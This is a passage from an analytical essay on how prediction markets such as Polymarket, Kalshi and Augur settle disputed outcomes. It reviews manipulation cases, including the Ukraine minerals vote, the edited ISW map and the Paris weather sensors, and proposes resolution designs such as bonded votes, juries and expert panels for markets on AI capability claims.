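The penalty is too small to have the effect Polymarket claims. A voter with 100,000 tokens, worth about $51,000 in May 2026, loses about $51 for backing the losing answer, while a holder of 1,000 Yes shares gains $1,000 if Yes wins. Lambur's defence is better, at least for small voters, since 100,000 tokens will hardly ever decide a vote. It also fits some of the rulings that upset traders. Garrick Wilhelm, a trader, lost $567 after voters ruled that a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a deal between Israel and Hezbollah. That ruling got 87% of the vote, a margin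 that a few interested voters probably could not have produced. The defence is much weaker for the ten largest wallets, because together they can decide most votes.

A large voter can also influence a ruling by announcing its vote early. Traders put about $12 million into a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. On March 29 the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 cents without any news. Devor attributes the rise to a voter with roughly 10% of the vote, who had announced a Yes on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved to No. Anyone who knew that either announcement was coming could have made money by trading before it, whichever way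 the vote ended.

### The Ukrainian minerals vote

The best-known suspected attack took place in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to give Trump rare earth metals before April. Under the rules listed on Struct's *Ukraine agrees to give Trump rare earth metals before April*, the two countries had to agree to a deal that explicitly involved Ukrainian rare earths. An announcement would count even if the deal never took effect, and the market was to be resolved using official information from both governments. Press reports put the market's size at $7 million, while Struct lists $9 million and 10,221 traders.

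In late March Trump said he expected to sign a deal soon, but the two governments had not announced one. Someone proposed Yes anyway, and another trader challenged the proposal. Between March 24 and 25 the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100%, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*. Token holders voted for Yes, and the market paid out even though there was no agreement. Someone who had spent $9,000 on Yes at 9 cents would have received $100,000.

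Reports of the vote differ. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) quotes Wu Blockchain, a crypto news account, as saying that one large holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, a quarter of all the votes, and profited from the false result. Yellow describes a single wallet with the same share. The 2025 article also cites a user who blamed negligence rather than an attack. According to this user, Polymarket published its note that the market was not ready to resolve after all the voters had submitted their sealed votes. The large voters then revealed their Yes votes to avoid the penalty, although they could have abstained.

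A quarter of the votes is too few to win alone, so other voters must also have backed Yes, perhaps only to be in the majority and avoid UMA's penalties. Even that innocent explanation is not reassuring, because it means the penalties can push voters toward an answer they know is wrong.

An announcement was enough, so a trader on the Yes side could argue that Trump's remark counted as one. But the rules required both countries to agree, and only one president had spoken.

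Polymarket admitted that the Ukraine market had resolved "against the expectations of our users and our clarification", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. The company refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". Devor found that Polymarket refunded traders in another case, when it thought UMA's voters had ruled wrongly. Traders therefore can't tell in advance whether the company will refund them after a bad ruling.

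Polymarket tightened the wording in its next market on the Ukraine mineral deal, which required both sides to sign or formally adopt a deal, according to Struct's *Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before May*. UMA later restricted proposals to a whitelist, which began with 37 addresses according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. The whitelist makes it harder for a stranger to start the process by proposing Yes in the hope that it passes, but it doesn't change the vote, where the minerals market went wrong.

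### When traders also vote

Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, worked out what rational people would do if they could bet on a decision and then help to make it. Their model has two players, Alice and Bob, who each hold a private piece of evidence pointing to Yes or No. Alice trades first, with a program that always offers a price and starts at 50 cents. Bob may trade next, but with some probability he stays out of the market. Both then vote. A share pays nothing if both vote No, 50 cents if they split and $1 if both vote Yes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes honestly.

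Alice always votes for the side she has bought, because that raises the value of her shares whatever Bob does. If Bob trades, his vote depends only on the price she leaves him. Suppose the program uses Hanson's formula with b set to 100, as in the psychology replication markets, and Alice has pushed the price up to p. Bob has two options:

- Agree with Alice. He buys Yes until the price is close to $1 and votes Yes. He earns 100 × ln(1/p).
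- Oppose her. He trades the price back to 50 cents and votes No. He earns 100 × ln(0.5 / √(p(1 − p))).

At a price of 60 cents, agreeing earns Bob about $51 and opposing earns him $2. At 90 cents, agreeing earns $11 and opposing earns $51. The two earn the same at 80 cents. Neither payoff depends on Bob's own evidence, so he ignores it.

If Bob is likely to trade, Alice sets the price at exactly 80 cents, which leaves him just enough profit to join her. She earns 100 × ln(0.8/0.5), or $47, and he earns $22. Their combined $69 is the most the program can lose. Chakraborty and Das call this the collusive equilibrium, although the two never have to talk. If Alice thinks Bob's evidence points to No, she bets on No and sets the price at 20 cents.

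The second kind of equilibrium arises only when Bob is very unlikely to trade. Alice then has to forecast his honest vote, so the price is a fair estimate of the outcome, and an observer who knows the model could work out Alice's evidence from it. In one example, which uses a different pricing formula and a 75% chance that Bob's evidence points to Yes, Bob must be at least 95.4% likely to stay out, so a 5% chance that he trades is enough to make collusion the rational choice.

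When Bob trades in the collusive case, the final price matches the outcome every time, but comparing the two would teach us almost nothing about the evidence the players held. A record of accurate prices is therefore poor evidence of honest rulings if the people who rule also trade.

Chakraborty and Das chose two players with equal power to model the worst case. UMA has many voters, who cast sealed votes, pay a small penalty for losing and usually choose between full payment and none. A single small voter there has much less influence than Bob. The model more closely fits a panel of two or three judges, which question writers often propose for vague claims about AI.

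### Changing the evidence

A trader who can't influence the resolver may be able to influence the source the resolver will consult. On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile hit open ground near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh, and Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported it in a live blog. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the market's rules, a missile that Israel intercepted did not count.

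Strangers wrote to Fabian asking him to change the report to say that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen. Somebody circulated a fake screenshot in which he agreed. A journalist at another outlet passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have bet on the market and offered the journalist a share of the winnings. Then a man calling himself Haim threatened Fabian's life, described where his family lived, and said Fabian was about to cost the bettors $900,000. Fabian says in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026) that he refused and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts. Fabian worries that other journalists may be less careful if promised a share of the winnings.

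In another case, somebody did change the source. Polymarket had a $1.3 million market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025, which was settled using a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington. According to Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15*, the answer was Yes if the map showed any part of a particular intersection in red by the deadline, even if Russia later lost control of it. That night, somebody at the institute coloured the intersection red, despite no sign of a Russian advance there. The market paid out, and by morning the red had gone. Some bettors stood to make a profit of up to 33,000%, having paid about a third of a cent per share.

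The institute confirmed an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), without mentioning betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* connected the edit to betting on Polymarket. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* found that the institute had removed a researcher's name from its website, and one unnamed source said the researcher had lost their job. Nobody has shown publicly that the person who changed the map also placed a bet, but the timing makes that the most likely explanation.

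The institute told 404 Media that it strongly objects to anyone using its maps to settle bets. It also began marking each day's map as provisional until its staff finish editing it. A contract that accepted only the finished map would have resolved to No, so better wording could have prevented this fraud. The same precaution works for any source that corrects itself, including leaderboards and benchmark scores.

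Measuring instruments can be targets too. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the official weather station at Paris's main airport recorded a sudden, brief jump in temperature. DL News reported that a few new Polymarket accounts won money on those two days. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the total bet on each day was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature contracts that month. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a criminal complaint for tampering. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that a French weather association suspects a betting scam.

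Traders can also legally influence a source by changing what it measures. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts pay according to the price at the end of each window. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied about 16,000 of them over two months and found bursts of buying or selling on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in the last seconds before settlement, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). They estimated that this trading transferred about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to sophisticated ones, or roughly $80 per contract.

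The researchers blame the contracts' design, not prediction markets in general. A trader with a large enough bet can afford to move the price of bitcoin for five seconds, but holding it there for an hour would cost far more because other traders would keep selling into the artificial price. A longer window, or an average over many readings, therefore makes this attack much less profitable. Polymarket's contract on the best AI model has a similar weakness because it settles on a leaderboard's ranking at noon on one day.

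None of these attacks requires a false ruling. In Myrnohrad and Paris, the resolver could read the source correctly and still pay the wrong people. Traders rarely dispute markets that settle on a price feed, but the lack of disputes offers no protection when somebody has moved the price before the feed records it.

### AI companies and their staff

An AI company may have more influence over a contract about its models than any voter. Chakraborty and Das list software releases, elections and sport among the standard cases in which traders can affect the outcome they bet on. An AI company decides when to release a model, which tests to enter and which results to publish. Its employees learn of these decisions early and can sometimes change them.

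Knowing a result affects a market differently from changing it. Just before OpenAI announced its olympiad score in July 2025, the odds of an AI gold were about 26%, although people in the company and its graders already knew the result. Any of them who bought Yes would have made about 74 cents per share. Such trades move the price toward the truth, and Hanson's neutrino laboratory was supposed to earn its money this way. But the sellers don't know what the buyers know. If outsiders expect to lose regularly to insiders, they will trade less, and then even well-informed people will have nobody to trade with.

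An employee who changes the outcome does more harm. Suppose there is a contract on whether a company will publish a certain result by December 31, and a No share costs 60 cents. For $60,000, an employee can buy 100,000 No shares, hold up the paper until January and collect $100,000. The employee wouldn't have to falsify anything, and outsiders could hardly tell the delay from an ordinary one. The delay lowers d in the price formula while the AI's ability stays the same.

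The timing of a disclosure alone can decide a market, as the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale showed. A company with a private model has even more control, because nobody else can run a test it chooses not to report.

AI companies have little reason to cheat for the winnings, because a market of a few million dollars is small compared with the value of their reputations. But a high price may be worth more to them than the payout, because journalists quote prices as neutral evidence. In a market as thin as the 2026 olympiad contract, a few hundred dollars can move the price a long way, so a company or an enthusiastic investor could treat any loss on the trade as advertising.

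Individual employees are the more realistic risk. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI said its policies forbid staff from using such information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. To enforce a rule like this, a company has to connect trades to a person, which is difficult when the trader uses an anonymous wallet or a friend's account.

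Similar cases in war and politics have drawn more attention from the authorities. According to Fabian, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian with using classified information to bet ahead of Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. After a run of well-timed bets on the US-Iran conflict, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined every settled Polymarket market for signs of a wider problem. By October 2026, Polymarket had investigated "dozens" of election-related cases, according to the headline of Utah Public Radio's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026).

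A question writer can reduce these risks by choosing events that no single company controls. An insider has much less power over the answer to "Will any public model score 80% on this test when independent testers run it in June?" than over the answer to "Will this company announce a score of 80% by June?" The first question costs more to settle because somebody has to run the test.

### Resolvers with opinions

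Resolvers can have an interest in the answer even if they own no shares. Someone who has predicted for years that AI will disappoint would be embarrassed to rule that it has succeeded, and a ruling of failure would embarrass someone who has raised money for an AI company. Most people qualified to judge a contested capability claim have expressed a public opinion about it.

The choice of judge can have a large effect on prices. Suppose traders think a claim is 50% likely to be true. A Yes share is worth 30 cents if the judge is a sceptic who accepts a true claim 60% of the time and never accepts a false one. It is worth 70 cents if the judge is an enthusiast who accepts every true claim and 40% of false ones. Traders who know the judge can allow for this, but a reader who sees one price without knowing the judge would badly misjudge how likely traders think the claim is to be true.

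The risk is greater when the author of a question also trades on it and decides the outcome. Even an honest author will more easily notice arguments that favour a position they already hold. The Manifold markets on the olympiad and on general AI left the hardest rulings to individual authors, and some of their criteria were written or clarified after trading had begun. Manifold uses play money, which limits the damage. In a real-money market, an author who trades on a question should let someone else decide the outcome.

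A judge's admission against their own interest, like Christiano's in the olympiad bet market, is much more convincing, but that market's rule did not require one. Requiring the more sceptical of two judges to concede replaces the bias toward Yes with one toward No, because a stubborn sceptic can always find another condition that the AI has failed to meet. Traders can at least see that bias in advance.

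An exchange that rules on its own contracts also has an interest in the decision, because it wants customers to trust it and may prefer the ruling that produces fewer complaints. A Kalshi spokesperson told Barron's that the company avoids disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible scenario. Domer, the professional trader who had criticised the Strategy ruling, said that neither Kalshi nor Polymarket had worked out how to resolve markets properly, and called for much more transparency from both.

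### What US law requires

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act allows a regulated exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces this, but exchanges usually certify their own contracts as compliant, so people can trade on a question without the agency approving it first. In March 2026, CFTC staff issued an advisory reminding prediction markets of their duties, and the agency asked for public comments on possible new rules.

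The rule covers Kalshi and the US exchange that Polymarket opened after buying a licensed exchange for $112 million. Polymarket had been out of the US market since a 2022 settlement with the CFTC, and Chepkova writes that handing disputes to UMA helped the company argue that its offshore platform was outside the agency's jurisdiction. But the vast majority of Polymarket's trading still happens on the international platform, where anonymous voters can rule on their own bets.

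Responsible Statecraft quoted a Forbes contributor who called the legal consequences of insider trading in prediction markets "virtually non-existent". Punishment was indeed rare as of late 2025, but a 2011 CFTC rule already prohibited fraud in these markets, including trading on information taken in breach of a duty to keep it secret. Proving such a breach requires an identifiable trader and an employer with a clear policy.

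The manipulation rule is hard to apply to AI contracts. A few executives can decide a model's release date, but a few officials also decide interest rates, and contracts on interest rates are common. The difference is that central banks have strict rules on secrecy and personal trading and announce decisions on a published schedule. Before listing a contract on an AI company, an exchange could ask for similar safeguards, such as a ban on staff trading and a test date fixed in advance. If the company refused, the exchange could still list a contract on independent tests of publicly available models.

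## Appeals, arbiters and expert panels

When traders dispute an answer on Polymarket, token holders vote and nobody reviews the vote. On Kalshi, the company's staff decide. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* compares other designs by who supplies the answer and who checks it. Three of them are blockchain projects: Augur; Reality.eth, where people post answers with deposits; and Kleros, which runs paid online juries.

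| Design | Who supplies the answer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Software that reads a published number | The same software |
| Kalshi | Company staff | Company staff |
| UMA | Someone who posts a bond | Token holders, after a challenge |
| Augur | A reporter named by the question's author | Token holders, who stake more in each round |
| Reality.eth | Anyone who posts a bond | An outside arbiter named by the question's author |
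| Kleros | Usually a system such as Reality.eth | A random jury, with a larger one on appeal |
| Layered protocol | Anyone who posts a bond | Token holders, then a trusted reviewer |

### Feeds and outside organisations

A data feed suits questions with a numerical answer. Several reporters read the same number, and software combines their reports, often by taking the median. If five reporters send 61, 61, 61, 62 and 95, the median is 61, so the mistaken 95 has no effect. But if the leaderboard they copy is wrong, all five reports will be wrong too, and a data feed can't be used to judge whether a model had too much human help.

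A venue can leave that kind of judgement to its staff or to an outside organisation. Rahman and colleagues mention that the Associated Press experimented with writing US election results onto the Ethereum blockchain, and they point out that a venue can replace an outside source without rebuilding the market. An AI testing organisation could be such a source. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) suggests using language models as a layer between software and human judges.

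### Augur's rising stakes

According to the 2018 text of *Augur*, whoever writes a question picks one reporter, who has three days after the event to post an answer and a deposit in Augur's token, REP. Token holders then have seven days to object by staking REP on a different answer. If they stake enough, their answer replaces the reporter's and another seven-day round begins.

To change the answer, challengers must stake 2A − 3S, where A is all the REP already staked on the question and S is the part staked on the answer they prefer. Suppose the reporter stakes 100 REP on Yes. Challengers need 200 to change the answer to No. Supporters of Yes then need 2 × 300 − 3 × 100 = 300 to change it back, and supporters of No need 600 after that. After each successful challenge, the leading side has twice as much at stake as the other. If its answer survives, it takes the losers' REP, a 50% profit.

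From the second challenge on, the stake needed to object doubles each time. If the reporter staked 0.01% of all REP, the ninth successful challenge would be the first to exceed 2.5% of the total supply, about nine weeks into the dispute. At that point Augur "forks", creating a separate copy of itself for each possible answer, and holders have up to 60 days to move their REP permanently into one of them. The copy that attracts the most REP decides the question. All of Augur's other unresolved markets have to wait during the fork.

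The fork is meant to make lying expensive. Augur's designers expect traders to abandon any copy in which holders lied, making the REP there worthless. They assume that honest holders would move at least 20% of all REP to the true copy, and that bets placed elsewhere on Augur's answers add up to at most half of Augur's own open interest. An attacker could then gain up to 1.5 times the open interest but would have to sacrifice 20% of all REP. The attack therefore loses money if all REP together is worth more than 7.5 times the open interest (1.5 / 0.2).

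This argument is weaker for a contested AI claim, because reasonable people might go on using both copies. If REP in the wrong copy kept 60% of its value, attackers would lose only 40% of the value they moved there. The total value of REP would then have to be almost 19 times the open interest.

Augur's designers also describe an attack in which someone writes a question, names her own website as the resolution source, and changes what it says after each round of a dispute. Honest reporters who check the site keep staking on whatever it shows, and some of them lose money however the market ends. An AI company could cause the same problem unintentionally by revising the scores on its results page during a dispute. Naming an archived copy of the page, saved at a fixed time, prevents this.

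In 2026 Augur publicly tested the fork with a market about NASA's Artemis II Moon mission. The Defiant's *REP jumps 50 in a week as dev gets community support* reported that Micah Zoltu, one of Augur's designers, had raised money for a deliberate fork, partly to filter out inactive token holders. Zoltu expected 12 to 20 weeks of disputes before the two-month fork. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a syndicated article close to the project's own view, described the fork while it was under way. Holders who did not move their REP in time could expect it to lose its value. The outcome of a Moon mission is easy to check, so the test mainly shows whether enough holders take part and gives little evidence of what they would do if they honestly disagreed.

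### Arbiters and juries

On Reality.eth, the person who asks a question chooses the final arbiter in advance and, according to the platform's *White paper*, also sets a waiting time. Anyone can post an answer with a bond, and each new answer restarts the clock. If the time runs out, the latest answer stands. According to *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer*, which uses an earlier name for Reality.eth, people who posted wrong answers lose their bonds, and most of that money goes to the last person who posted the right one. At any point, someone can pay the arbiter to decide.

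A market on an AI claim could name a panel of specialists and call on them only if someone objected. This comes close to Hanson's proposal, in which traders knew the judging organisation before they bet. According to Reality.eth, arbiters can charge enough to cover thorough work, because people will ask for a ruling only when they have more to gain than the fee. In a small market, the fee can leave a wrong answer standing. If the specialists charge $5,000, a trader who would win $3,000 on shares will ask for a ruling only if the other side's bond is worth more than $2,000. A higher minimum bond solves that problem but discourages people from posting answers.

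Kleros can serve as the arbiter. Its jurors stake a token to join specialised courts, and the system draws them at random, with better odds for those who stake more. According to *Accord* (2026), jurors vote in secret, and those who side with the winning answer receive fees plus the stakes of those who don't. Each appeal doubles the jury and adds one juror, so a jury of 3 becomes 7 and then 15, which makes bribing a majority more expensive.

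Paying jurors a flat fee would not work, because a juror who doesn't care about the outcome could collect it for a random vote. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) makes this point and looks for payments that reward jurors for studying the evidence. Like UMA, Kleros relies on voters expecting each other to vote honestly. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) noted that nobody had measured how often Kleros juries were wrong.

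A larger jury is more accurate only when the typical juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 78% of the time with 3 jurors, 87% with 7 and 95% with 15. But suppose a question about an AI test depends on a technical point that most jurors misunderstand, and each has only a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then right 35% of the time with 3 jurors and only 21% with 15. Appealing to a larger jury makes a wrong answer more likely in such a case, so it is better to send appeals on technical questions to people with more expertise.

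### A vote with a reviewer behind it

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* proposes a protocol that keeps Polymarket's cheap first stage and adds a reviewer who can punish dishonest voters.

1. Proposals and challenges work as they do on Polymarket.
2. After a challenge, the protocol estimates the most that anybody could gain from a wrong decision, for example from the open interest. It uses this to calculate how much stake the vote needs.
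3. The protocol announces a reward, and voters choose how much stake to commit. If they commit too little, the market waits for a later round. If all the voters together don't have enough, it can go straight to the reviewer.
4. Voters check the evidence and vote. The result is final, and the winners can collect their money immediately.
5. The protocol keeps the winning voters' stake locked during a review period. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can post a bond and appeal to the reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the protocol takes the stake behind the wrong answer and uses it to compensate traders.

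The required stake is π/α, where π is the most that anyone could gain from a wrong decision and α is the share of the votes needed to control the result. Suppose a false Yes is worth up to $2 million to the traders who want it, and half the votes are enough. The vote then needs at least $2 million / 0.5 = $4 million in stake. The attackers would have to put up half of that, $2 million, and would lose it all on appeal, so at best they would break even. If the total stake were only $3 million, they could win the vote with $1.5 million and still gain $500,000 after losing their stake.

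Raising the threshold to UMA's 65% would lower the requirement to about $3.1 million, but it would let holders of just over 35% of the votes block a decision.

Voters can back several markets with the same stake, so the protocol also checks that no voter is overcommitted. Suppose one voter with $1 million is the only backer of two markets that each need $600,000. Either market would be safe alone, but together they need $1.2 million, so one has to wait.

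### What the voters cost

The protocol pays a fixed reward for each market, which voters share in proportion to their stakes. A voter takes part if their share covers the cost of checking the evidence. For example, two voters with $2.5 million and $1.5 million could together supply the $4 million above. If checking costs each of them $4, the smaller voter, who gets 37.5% of the reward, will join once the reward reaches $10.67. A small reward can therefore attract millions in stake, as long as there are wealthy voters and the evidence is easy to check.

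The researchers simulated the cost with 3,029 past Polymarket disputes, using the open interest at the time of each challenge and UMA voters' stakes. They assumed that a voter's average checking cost was $0.20 with AI tools, $1 for about 5 minutes of human work, or $4 for about 20 minutes. They also grouped the disputes into 401 batches, with the disputes in each batch voted on together, and applied a more cautious method of setting rewards.

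| Average cost of checking | Reward that covers 99% of single markets | Reward for the median batch | Reward that covers 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | about $20 | $2.53 | $200 |
| $1 | about $120 | $12.64 | $1,002 |
| $4 | about $480 | $50.53 | $4,009 |

One lost $750 bond would pay the voters in nearly all single markets. But most contested AI claims take far longer than twenty minutes to check. The required reward rises in proportion to the checking cost, so if a specialist needs a day's work worth $800, or 200 times $4, the median batch would need a reward of about $10,000, and covering 99% of single markets would take about $96,000. The simulation also leaves out the cost of the reviewer.

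In 24 of the disputes, the required stake was more than all UMA voters had. The researchers excluded these markets from the simulation, but they point to a weakness in UMA itself, since controlling the vote would have cost attackers less than they could have gained. In some periods, UMA's total stake was worth too little to secure even one $5 million market.

### What the protocol cannot guarantee

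A successful appeal punishes the voters but does not reverse the payout. The researchers chose this so that traders could collect quickly, and the stake the voters lose can compensate for much of the harm. But the market's record would still show the wrong answer, so anyone who later cited it as evidence that an AI had passed a test would also need to know about the appeal.

The length of the review period is also a problem for AI claims. The simulation used 48 hours as an example, and a longer period would tie up voters' stake for longer. Two days would have been enough to catch the three OpenAI papers that the company withdrew the day after publishing them, but not if it took a month to discover that a model had seen the test questions in training.

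The security proof also assumes that every market has a correct answer, and that voters can find it from public evidence and do check before they vote. It assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always rules correctly. The researchers therefore leave out ambiguous markets such as the one on Zelensky's suit. Contested AI claims can fall outside the proof because experts disagree about whether the help a system received was allowed, or because the evidence is in a company's private records. The protocol can still decide those cases, but its guarantee does not apply.

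### Paying traders to report the truth

Instead of punishing liars, a market can pay arbiters enough to make honesty the better choice. In *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) designed such payments for arbiters who may hold shares in the market they judge. They built on Chakraborty and Das's model, in which people vote for the outcome they bet on.

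Each arbiter reports Yes or No without seeing the other reports. A Yes share then pays the fraction of a dollar equal to the fraction of arbiters who said Yes, so if 7 out of 10 say Yes, it pays 70 cents. With ten arbiters, one report changes the value of each share by only 10 cents, while under an ordinary all-or-nothing payout it can sometimes change it by a full dollar.

The system also pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays them only if their reports match. Let μ₁ be the chance that the second arbiter says Yes if the first thinks the answer is Yes, and μ₀ the chance if the first thinks it is No. Let c be the midpoint between μ₁ and μ₀. Two matching No reports earn each arbiter k × c, and two matching Yes reports earn each k × (1 − c), where the constant k sets the size of the payments.

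Suppose μ₁ is 0.9 and μ₀ is 0.2, so c is 0.55. An arbiter who thinks the answer is No expects 0.8 × 0.55k = 0.44k for saying so and 0.2 × 0.45k = 0.09k for saying Yes, so lying costs 0.35k. If this arbiter owns 1,000 Yes shares and there are ten arbiters, lying also raises the value of the shares by $100. To remove the incentive to lie, 0.35k must be at least $100, so k must be at least about $286. At that value of k, an honest arbiter expects to be paid around $120, and all ten together about $1,200.

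Arbitration costs more when the question is unclear. If μ₁ is 0.6 and μ₀ is 0.5, an arbiter's own opinion is weak evidence of what the others will report, so the constant k has to rise to $2,000, and the ten arbiters together cost about $5,400.

Freeman and colleagues would pay for this with trading fees. They calculated that a fee of 4% to 5% is enough in the worst case, where an arbiter buys every share at the lowest possible price, if the question is perfectly clear and no arbiter has put in more than 0.1% of the money in the market. By the same formula, the fee rises to about 15% if the gap between μ₁ and μ₀ is only 0.1, or if one arbiter has put in 1% of the money. Small markets on vague AI claims would often have both problems.

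The arbiters could also earn more by agreeing on an answer in advance. In the first example, if all ten always said No, each would earn 0.55k, or about $157, compared with $120 for honest work. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements can pay more than honesty. They recommend assigning arbiters after trading closes, to stop people buying shares in markets they expect to judge. This also makes it harder for arbiters to agree on an answer ahead of time.

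### Standing councils

A council of experts, such as the one Metaculus can appoint, can answer questions that no published source will settle, like how much computing power went into the year's largest AI training run or what share of office work AI has taken over. It can give its best estimate instead of a Yes or No, though each answer may require a small research project.

A standing council has an advantage over a new panel for each market because traders can study its past rulings and estimate how strict it is. If it has already decided that a system may use a calculator, it can apply the same rule to the next question. It can also review the wording of a question before trading begins.

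The drawback is that everyone knows years in advance whom to lobby. Companies could hire members, fund their research or invite them to exclusive demonstrations. Short terms and random selection from a larger group reduce this risk, but they also make the rulings less consistent. A council also has no special access to the facts, so if a company refuses to show its records, the members may know little more than the traders.

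### A panel for one AI claim

A prediction market might be about whether a particular AI model can fix software bugs well enough for experienced programmers to accept 80% of its fixes. Programmers disagree about which fixes are acceptable, so the market needs judges as well as a test.

For the test, the organisers name the model version and write 50 new, unpublished bugs. The model gets one attempt at each, with a two-hour limit, no internet access and no human help. The market resolves to Yes if the judges accept at least 35 fixes. With these numbers, s is 97% and f is about 10%, as in the replication example.

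Those figures assume perfect judges. If a single judge grades each fix and is wrong 10% of the time, a model whose true score is 80% will pass only about 79% of the time. If three judges grade each fix and the majority decides, that rises to about 94%, assuming the judges make mistakes independently.

The organisers publish a list of 15 qualified programmers, including both sceptics and enthusiasts, before trading starts so that traders can look up their opinions. After trading closes, the organisers draw five names from the list to form the panel. Members must not own shares in this market or a matching market elsewhere, or have a financial interest in the model's developer or its competitors.

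The reasoning behind π/α still applies. If each judge earns $2,500 and would lose it for cheating, three judges who form a corrupt majority risk only $7,500 in total. In any larger market, the panel's honesty depends on the members' reputations and on attackers not knowing whom to bribe until late.

The panel publishes a draft ruling with every grade, a short reason for each rejection and the name of each judge. Traders have five days to point out factual mistakes. If someone posts a bond and appeals, seven of the remaining ten people on the list regrade the disputed fixes.

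Unlike the layered protocol, this market should pay out only after the appeal, so that its final record matches the final ruling. The delay would cost traders little. If the appeal takes 14 days and traders want a 5% annual return, waiting costs them about 0.2% of their money, or $1,900 on $1 million.

Anyone can ask for a clarification of the rules until two weeks before trading closes. The organisers publish every answer to everybody at the same time, and then nobody may change the wording. This deadline would have prevented the late note in the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale, but it also means the panel may find a gap too late to fix it. The judges then follow the plain meaning of the published text, and the market is void if fewer than four of the five agree on that meaning.

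The market is also void if the developer withdraws the named version, if the bugs leak before the test or if the judges can grade fewer than 45 fixes. When a market is invalid, Augur pays the same amount for every answer, because its shares change hands freely and it can't undo the trades. A better rule is to pay each share's average price from the month before the problem arose. Traders then get roughly what they thought the share was worth, so the risk of a void market hardly affects the price. Augur also makes the question's author post a deposit and lose it if the market turns out to be invalid, which gives authors a reason to write clearly.

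*The budget.* At $100 an hour, the costs might look like this:

| Item | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 50 bugs, four hours each | 200 | $20,000 |
| Grading, three judges for half an hour per fix | 75 | $7,500 |
| Meetings and written reasons, ten hours per judge | 50 | $5,000 |
| An appeal, seven judges on ten fixes | 35 | $3,500 |
| Computing | | $1,000 |
| Total | 360 | $37,000 |

For another $1,500, the judges could also grade ten fixes by human programmers without knowing which fixes were human-written. That would show whether a sceptical judge was rejecting good work just because it looked like an AI's.

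A 2% trading fee would cover the panel's $37,000 cost if traders put in $1.85 million. That fee could have raised enough from Polymarket's June 2026 contract on the best AI model, but it would have raised about $200 from the contract on the 2026 olympiad. To fund a panel, most markets on AI claims would need a sponsor who wants to know the answer.

Recruiting qualified panellists may be harder than funding the panel. Many of the best-qualified judges work for AI companies or own shares in them, and excluding them could leave a panel that knows less about how models cheat on tests. The organisers could let these experts give evidence in public but not vote.

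### Paying on a scale

The bug-fixing market could pay in proportion to the score instead of using a pass mark. If the judges accepted 38 of the 50 fixes, a Yes share would pay 76 cents. One disputed fix would then change the payout by 2 cents, whereas with a pass mark of 35 it could change the payout by a full dollar. Traders and judges would have much less reason to argue over any single fix.

The price would then forecast the score instead of the probability that the model passes. A price of 70 cents could mean that traders are sure the model will score about 70%, or that they expect either a very high or a very low score. Someone deciding whether to use the model would want to know which. A second contract on whether the model reaches the pass mark would show this, but it would split a small group of traders between two markets.

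A scale is less useful when it measures the judges' opinions instead of a score. If a panel rules that a claim is "70% true", it could mean that the AI did most of the work, that the evidence is good but incomplete, or that seven out of ten members were convinced. A panel might also choose a middle value to avoid criticism. In Freeman and colleagues' system, the payout at least has a definite meaning, because it is the fraction of arbiters who said Yes.

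### Random audits

Venues could also have experts review a random sample of rulings, including unappealed ones. This is a weak way to stop large frauds. If a reviewer checks only one ruling in ten, attackers expect to lose only a tenth as much of their stake, so the required stake rises from π/α to π/(0.1 × α). In the $2 million example, it would be $40 million instead of $4 million.

Audits would be more useful for measuring how often resolvers make mistakes. If experts checked 200 random rulings and found 6 wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 3%, with a margin of roughly 1% to 6%. Counting errors separately for true and false claims would let readers estimate s and f in the price formula.

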